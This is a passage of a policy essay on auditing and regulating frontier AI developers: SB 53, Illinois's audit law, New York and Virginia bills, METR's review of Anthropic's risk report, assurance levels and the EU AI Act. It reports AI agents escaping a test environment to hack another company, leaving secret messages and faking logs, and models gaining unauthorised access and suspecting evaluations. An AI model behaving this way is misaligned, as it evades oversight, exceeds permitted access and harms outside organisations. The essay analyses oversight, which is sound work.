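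Good faith would not necessarily clear OpenAI of a violation. SB 53 excuses false or misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what an ambiguous promise required, and OpenAI, which drafted it, would argue for the less demanding reading. An auditor with access to the release decision could at least have established which reading OpenAI's staff used at the time.

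### The Hugging Face breach

In a more serious case in the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the definition and found the answer less clear. Three of the four categories did not apply because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below the catastrophic level, which left only deception of the developer. When they wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it easier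 to argue that the agents deceived their developer.

The exemption for safety evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, so KQED's account is wrong to treat the incident as exempt simply because it occurred during a safety evaluation. The greater obstacle to the law covering the incident is the requirement that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". An autonomous attack on another company is arguably evidence of that, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the harm was limited and fell far short of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

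They also point out that the definition is circular, because a developer has to report an incident only if it reveals a greater risk, but officials often cannot tell whether it does until someone has investigated. They suggest requiring reports of unexpected events, dangerous new abilities and serious security failures even when nobody has been harmed. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable for routine intrusions, but a model escaping its developer's control is the kind of event that the legislature gave as a reason for passing the law.

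Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, says SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits. An audit might have revealed weak containment before the escape, but an annual audit could have missed a test set up only a few weeks earlier. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local he had no regrets and still preferred federal regulation.

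Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

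On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a proposed law that would have state-assigned evaluators oversee large developers, strengthen whistleblower protection and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training or use (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)). Because the state would assign the evaluators, a developer could not choose a lenient one.

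### The First Amendment objection

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Companies can therefore challenge a transparency law as "compelled speech". The outcome often depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- The most lenient comes from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. The government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its products or services if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unduly burdensome.
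- Intermediate scrutiny generally applies to other regulation of commercial speech. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than it needs to.
- Strict scrutiny applies when the state compels a company to express opinions or take a position on a contested subject. The state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.

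A California law required social media platforms to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they moderated them. The state called this factual information about a commercial service. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the reports would make platforms express views on controversial subjects. It applied strict scrutiny and found that X was likely to win its challenge to those provisions.

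xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, is now challenging AB 2013, a California law that has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague, as IAPP and Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describe.

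In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, rejecting xAI's argument for strict scrutiny. He also found that xAI had not identified its alleged trade secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land. He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win and, as Mondaq stresses, did not rule that the law was constitutional.

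xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Bonta told the court in July that the law requires facts that help consumers choose between AI products, which is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speech against government control, supported the state on this point. It argued that governments need substantial freedom to require accurate information about commercial products. The appeal was still pending in July, when CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected an opinion later in the year.

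A ruling for xAI could affect some parts of SB 53 and RAISE more than others. The duty to publish a framework is more open to challenge than the duty to disclose plain facts, such as a model's release date and supported languages, because a framework must explain how the company judges catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree, using the state's definition. A developer could compare this to the moderation reports in *X Corp.* The state could answer that the framework is about the developer's own product and that the company can choose its own thresholds and methods. Even if the developer won, SB 53 has a severability clause, so a court could strike down the duty to publish a framework and leave incident reporting and whistleblower protection in force.

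## Illinois: the first required audits of frontier developers

Illinois took most of its frontier AI law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), from California and New York. Unlike the laws in those states, it also requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year and publish the auditor's report. The state Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May 2026 and the House passed it 110–0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill had sponsors from both parties. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, despite what Levi and colleagues describe as the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

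The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency. The duties to follow a safety framework and undergo an annual audit start on 1 January 2028. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

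The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029. Auditors would also have little to examine early in 2028, because Illinois will have only just begun requiring developers to follow their frameworks.

### Who may carry out the audit

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The final text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring specialists. The auditor doesn't need a licence or the state's approval.

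Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's results. These rules clearly exclude an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but they might not exclude one that earns large consulting fees from it, because the Act does not define "financial interest". Auditors must at least disclose their conflicts of interest in the report.

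Unlike the EU's rules for large platforms, the Act does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. It also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor it finds too critical.

Legislators tightened these rules as the bill progressed. The first version of the audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), had no conflict-of-interest rules and required only that audits follow "best practices". The final Act also requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards".

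### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. For example, it can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

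The Act does not mention interviews with staff or direct access to models. An auditor could argue that "materials" includes test logs, but it would be harder to argue that the word covers interviews with engineers. Interviews matter because documents may describe a procedure that staff routinely ignore. An auditor could still make interviews a condition of taking the job, since auditing standards generally expect auditors to question staff, but a developer could look for an auditor who asked for less.

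The Act also does not say who settles a dispute over what is reasonably necessary. But the auditor must describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed, so readers may be able to tell whether an audit relied entirely on paperwork.

### What the report must contain and who can read it

The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements under audit
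- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough authority
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
- the methods and the nature of the information reviewed.

The words "substantially" and "material" give the auditor a lot of discretion. For example, an auditor could decide that a developer's failure to run one promised test before one release was too minor to report. The Illinois General Assembly amendment would have left less discretion by requiring the report to cover "any identified instances of noncompliance".

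Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions", along with a high-level summary. It must also send the redacted version to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use, plus five years.

The developer decides what to redact from its own audit report, on the same grounds that California and New York permit. The auditor can check whether the developer's earlier redactions, such as those in a transparency report, followed the rules, but the developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has finished.

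State officials can request access to the report, but the developer may make the same kinds of redaction as it may for the public. The first version of the bill would have let the developer withhold from officials only what federal law required it to withhold. The final Act exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. But the Act gives officials no right to demand an unredacted report, and the Attorney General might have to sue the developer to get it.

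### Penalties and private lawsuits

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer's violations include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement and failing to follow its own framework. If each missed audit counted as one violation, the maximum penalty for skipping three in a row would be $7 million.

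An unfavourable audit brings no automatic penalty, but it could give the Attorney General evidence that the developer broke its own framework. The Act's penalties apply only to developers, not to auditors who do careless work.

Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, so a person harmed by a model cannot bring a claim just because the developer skipped its audit. But the Act leaves other legal remedies in place, so they could still sue for negligence, for example, and use the published report as evidence.

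### The Act or the developer's own framework?

Commentators disagree about what the auditor has to check. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Cooley, and Levi and colleagues describe the audit as a check on compliance with the Act, while NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes it as a check on compliance with the developer's own framework.

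The audit clause in Section 10 of the Act covers "the requirements of this Section". One of those requirements is that a large developer must comply with its framework, so the audit must check whether it does. The audit also covers the duties in Section 10 that Illinois copied from California and New York, on framework contents, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements.

The rules on incident reports, registration and whistleblowers are in other sections of the law. An auditor therefore does not have to check whether a developer reported an incident within 72 hours, unless the developer promised to do so in its framework.

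Section 10 does not set a minimum level of safety. Suppose a developer's framework classes a model as a biological danger only if it can guide a novice through all ten stages of making a pathogen, and its new model can do so for only nine. The developer runs the test as promised, records the result and releases the model without extra safeguards. The auditor should then report that the developer complied with its framework.

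A second developer promises to add safeguards if a model succeeds at five stages and to repeat the test after every update. It adds the safeguards but forgets one of the repeat tests. Its model is probably safer than the first developer's, but the auditor might still report a material deviation and the state could seek a penalty, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

The ban on false statements gives the auditor one way to examine the substance of a developer's safety claims. If the first developer publicly claimed that its model posed no meaningful biological risk, the auditor would have to consider whether the nine-stage result made that claim misleading. But the good-faith exception might protect the claim, and a developer can avoid this scrutiny by saying little about its results.

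The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that several developers' frameworks are too vague to audit, citing promises such as "we may also solicit external expert input". It wants other states to set standards for what counts as an adequate framework.

### Objections to the audit requirement

Three technology trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress) opposed the bill, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The groups argued that compulsory audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, established audit methods or agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that auditors and developers have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law will create demand for the missing expertise.

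The lack of safety standards is a less serious problem because auditors check whether a company did what it promised, such as running a particular test, rather than whether its safeguards are good enough. This is closer to ordinary compliance work. But the trade groups have a point about methods. "Generally accepted auditing standards" cover how to plan work and gather evidence, but not how many test records to sample or how serious a departure from a safety framework must be to count as material. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same company. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that the state's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

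Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm suggests that companies already auditing cybersecurity or algorithms could acquire the missing expertise by 2028. Illinois does not need many auditors, because few developers have both a frontier model and more than $500 million in annual revenue. But such a small market is also a risk, because an auditor with few possible clients would depend heavily on keeping each one.

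Developers also worry about how others will use the reports. Cooley warns that an audit could become a "roadmap" for regulators and provide evidence for lawsuits. It advises companies to consider legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. Supporters of audits could reply that a report is supposed to reveal gaps between a company's promises and its conduct. Cooley also says that a good audit can lower the risk of regulatory inquiries and expose weaknesses before they lead to lawsuits.

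The fear of lawsuits could still make the reports less useful. Developers may favour auditors who write cautiously, or ask for narrow audits. An Illinois developer must publish, whereas New York City's employers could commission a bias audit and then decline to post the results. The developer can look for problems in private first, though, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the legal duty begins. This could help developers fix failings early, although the public might never learn about them.

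The law also adds to the state rules that developers must follow. But Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it as substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal rules must also require independent audits, a condition that legislators added after the first version.

### New York's proposed verifiers

New York left audits out of the RAISE Act, but two bills would add them. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) on 15 May, and it was still in committee in late July, according to FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026). An Assembly version, New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), followed on 29 July and went to committee the same day. The legislature's two-year term ends in December, so sponsors would have to reintroduce either bill if it had not passed by then.

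The Assembly bill would correct several weaknesses in the Illinois law:

| | Illinois law | New York Assembly bill |
|---|---|---|
| State approval of auditors | None | Required from 2029 |
| Main subject of the audit | All of Section 10, including compliance with the framework | Compliance with the framework |
| Vague frameworks | No specific duty to report them | Auditor must say where more clarity or detail may be needed |
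| Published by | Developer, within 30 days of receiving the report | Auditor, within 60 days of completing the report |
| What the public can read | Summary and redacted report | Summary only |
| What state officials can read | Redacted report | Unredacted report on request |

The auditor would also check whether the developer's redactions followed the rules and whether its statements to the public or government contradicted the audit's findings. By July 2028, the office that administers the RAISE Act would have to set rules for accrediting auditors and specify how much access they get. It could also temporarily bar an auditor's former employees from taking jobs with frontier developers.

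Letting the auditor write the published summary would prevent the developer from describing the findings too favourably. But the public could not check the summary against the report, which New York's bill exempts from public records requests. New York's version therefore depends more on capable state officials, while Illinois gives journalists and researchers more information.

### Virginia's study and California's voluntary scheme

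Virginia and California considered a different approach, in which the state recognises independent verification organisations (IVOs) and developers choose whether to use them. Fathom, which campaigns for this model, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that companies would join to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it".

As introduced, Virginia's bill would have let organisations apply to a state technology agency for a licence as an independent verification organisation (Virginia Public Access Project, *SB384*, 2026). In February a Senate committee proposed replacing the scheme with a study (Virginia General Assembly, *Senate Bill No. 384*, 2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger approved the House version on 8 April, and it took effect on 1 July (FastDemocracy, *HB 797*, 2026).

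The resulting law, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), required the commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether an IVO system would be feasible. The commission had to consider whether anyone can measure the relevant risks, what the system would cost and, if it recommended a system, whether the state could license the organisations. Fathom (2026) called Virginia the first state to advance the IVO framework through legislation. That is true only in a limited sense, because the law creates no IVOs and places no duties on developers.

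California's SB 813 went further but also lost its most controversial feature. The 2025 version proposed "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" that could certify AI systems. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2026), certification might have protected developers from civil liability for those systems. That protection would have given companies a strong incentive to take part, but it could also have made it harder for people harmed by a certified model to win compensation.

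By July 2026, California's SB 813 proposed a state commission that would write minimum and advanced safety standards. Fathom sponsored the bill, AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Legislators later removed the commission too. The Assembly passed the final version by 67 votes to 6 on 30 August (LegiScan's *CA SB813*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

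The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider the IVOs' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. IVOs may charge market rates but cannot make payment depend on the result. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its standards and methods.

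No developer has to hire an IVO, and passing an assessment does not give a developer immunity. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could present a favourable audit as evidence of care, but the injured person could argue that the auditor missed the danger. An unfavourable audit could help the injured person, so a company that doubts it would pass has a reason not to commission one.

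California's list could eventually help developers find auditors for Illinois, since a state designation would be some evidence of competence. It will probably come too late for the first round of audits, because California's deadline for setting the criteria is the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and organisations will still have to apply.

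## A voluntary trial: METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Illinois will not require audits until 2028, but some developers already let outsiders review their safety claims. The nonprofit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. METR read nonpublic material for the review and, unlike a compliance auditor, judged whether the argument was good enough.

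### Anthropic's case for low risk

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report on the models it had in mid-July. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's main worry is a model that uses wide access inside an organisation, such as an AI company or a government, to tamper with systems or decisions. The model might, for example, alter safety research results or hide a flaw in code for a later model to exploit. The most capable models covered were Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic used only in-house.

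Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests this part of its case on eight claims. The most important are:

- The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to deliberately undermine Anthropic's oversight.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to do catastrophic harm.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is very unlikely if it would affect the model's behaviour in general. If it would appear only in particular situations, the expected harm is low.
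- Monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is less confident of this for misalignment that is both unnoticed and general, where it calls prevention only "somewhat likely".

Much depends on the first claim, because Anthropic counts the lack of severe misalignment in its earlier models as evidence that the newer ones are safe. This is good evidence only if the earlier models could not have hidden such misalignment.

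Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong. For example, its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believed, or might recognise tests more often.

### What METR saw and what it concluded

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without new tests of the models or interviews with staff. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". For a review of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to its questions.

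Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

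Even METR's view of what Mythos 5 could not do was partly a matter of judgement. Before the model's release, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no other public model METR had evaluated could solve, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

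The public version of the risk report left out some examples that METR could read. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers of this without revealing the examples, which is one of the main advantages of giving a reviewer confidential access.

### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic does not appear to have replied directly to the review. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get "employee-like access". Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, writes that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Under the terms he reports, Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes, but can require redactions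 in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November METR published two assessments of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using extensive non-public data it had received for the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

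The public could check less of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In both assessments, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the October review, by contrast, METR had little access but nothing was redacted.

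### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two reviews can reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Evidence the auditor gathers | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Usually a few weeks | Queries to several versions of one system, with some safeguards switched off; a little internal information | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; company documents; interviews with key staff about who is responsible for what | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
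| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, logs, records of computing use and decisions, past incidents, staff from several departments | Repeats of some of the company's tests; checks on how staff make decisions in practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, continuously | Full internals of every model; authority to examine any system or decision | Automated monitoring of models and computing use; reviews of major decisions as they happen | Deception that involves compromised monitoring or several parties working together |
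| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | Tamper-evident records, hardware, and buildings at short notice | Separate checks by several teams; tests of hardware for tampering; unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating; hardware compromised before delivery |

At AAL-1, an auditor could report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could confirm that the company's own test results were repeatable and that it followed its release procedure. AAL-4 is designed for cases where the parties have strong reasons to cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

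Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

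### Where the METR review falls

On its own, the October review does not meet AAL-1. METR read unpublished material and has the necessary expertise, but the review did not include the system tests or staff interviews expected at that level. The review and METR's earlier tests of Mythos 5 together come close to meeting it. The review also covered more than a typical AAL-1 audit, because Anthropic's argument depends on how the company monitors its models in everyday internal use. But METR had only Anthropic's account of that monitoring, so the broader scope did not strengthen the evidence.

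A review at a low level can still be useful. METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic's evidence did not justify confidence in its conclusion, and an expert can establish that by reading the argument closely. Deeper access matters more for showing that an argument is right, because the reviewer must then check whether the facts behind it are true.

METR did more extensive work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) later said that the project's breadth and depth of access had let it limit its estimate of the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. It also preferred periodic reviews of a whole company to reviews of one model at release. This approach is closer to AAL-2, as are the November assessments.

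The new employee-like access could provide some of what AAL-3 requires if it lasts for years. AAL-3 also requires that auditors have the authority to examine anything they think relevant, whereas METR has access because Anthropic allows it. Three METR staff members co-wrote the paper that proposed the levels, so METR helped write the scale on which others may judge it.

### Models that suspect a test

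Even an auditor with full access has to infer how a model will behave in real use from how it behaves in tests. If the model suspects it is being tested, it may behave differently, and a good result then reveals little about its behaviour in real use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already given this as a reason why Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident.

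The problem persists in newer models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the post, found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

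The 96% figure makes it hard to rule out that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, though it does not prove this. At that rate, only about 40 of every 1,000 cases would show how the model behaves when it does not mention a possible test, and even then it might have suspected one without saying so. The figure also concerns a newer model than the ones in Anthropic's August report, so it does not directly contradict METR's verdict on those.

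A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic or its partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

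Auditors can rely less on tests by studying records of what models did in ordinary work, but the number of records makes this difficult. Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant ones, which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found these while gathering transcripts to share with METR, so preparing for an outside review exposed a gap before the reviewers had reported anything. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged. It found no further cases that were as serious. An outside team searching that many transcripts would also need AI, and if it used Claude, it would be relying on a model from the company under review.

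### What a law can and cannot supply

METR's work has depended on Anthropic's consent. The company decided what to share, could have blocked the October review and can still end the new arrangement. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust that helps govern Anthropic may request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. A statute can replace consent with a right of access and a duty to publish, as the Illinois audit clause partly does. It can also apply to developers that would never volunteer.

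Independence is harder to legislate for. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and social ties that might disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. A ban on financial interests alone would not address these ties. METR's critical review in October is evidence that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic does, but one review cannot show how METR would act if it expected to lose access for criticising Anthropic.

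A legal right of access would also achieve little if the law required only a compliance audit, which would not have examined Anthropic's case for low risk. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Requiring audits cannot create reliable test methods. A law could require an auditor to measure the limits of a model's abilities, but METR could not do this for Mythos 5 with the tasks it had. Developers face the same problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show how much they are improving.

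A shortage of skilled auditors is also likely to be a greater constraint than money. A large developer could easily afford a $1 million AAL-2 audit, but the audit needs people who understand AI evaluation, security and corporate governance. Brundage and colleagues list rapidly increasing the number of auditors among the most urgent challenges. They also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, which would protect independence but temporarily rule out some of the best-qualified people.

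## The European Union: the AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to many of the same companies as the American state laws but grew out of product safety law. It distinguishes AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale, sometimes carried out by an outside body. Developers of general-purpose models must disclose information about them, and those with the most advanced models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. The Act does not require these developers to bring in outside evaluators, though a voluntary code of practice does, with exceptions.

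### Who assesses a high-risk system

A conformity assessment checks whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, risk management, human oversight and accuracy. Illinois, by contrast, largely judges developers against their own promises. A "notified body", a certification organisation approved by a national authority, carries out any outside assessment. A developer that substantially modifies its system needs a new assessment.

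Most developers will assess their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who carries out the assessments. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, adjusted the rules for products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as remote identification and emotion recognition | The developer, if it has fully applied the official European standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body |
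| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit scoring | The developer |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the safety law for that product requires |

In a self-assessment, the developer verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements and checks its design process, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. A notified body examines the documentation and the quality management system, which it continues to supervise.

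Software that ranks job applicants therefore needs an independent bias audit in New York City but no outside assessor in the EU. The EU's requirements are much broader than New York's single formula, but the developer assesses its own compliance. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment is working and whether there are enough notified bodies.

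Developers normally choose their notified body, as platforms choose their auditors under the Digital Services Act. The Omnibus created an exception for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI, is responsible for the assessment and assigns it to a notified body. The developer pays that body but does not choose it, which removes one of the main threats to an auditor's independence. Few systems are likely to qualify, however.

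### Sixteen months' delay, or longer

The requirements for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

The delay could also reduce the number of outside assessments. A biometrics company must use a notified body if no official standards or specifications exist. If standards organisations finish their work by December 2027, more of these companies will be able to assess their own systems.

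Systems already on sale when the requirements begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before then, later units of the same type are also exempt. A company could launch a hiring tool in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without a conformity assessment. AI products seldom stay unchanged for long, so the exemption matters most for simple or rarely updated software. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

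### General-purpose models

Every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Only the summary is aimed mainly at the public. The documentation is for regulators and companies that build products on the model.

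The Act adds duties for developers of models "with systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. They must notify the Commission, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. They must also evaluate the models using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). This evaluation duty does not require testers from outside the company.

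The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no equivalent of the $500 million revenue test in California, New York and Illinois, so it can reach smaller companies. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, let developers contest the presumption quickly or add tests based on what a model can do.

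The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the transition period for older models comes from the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
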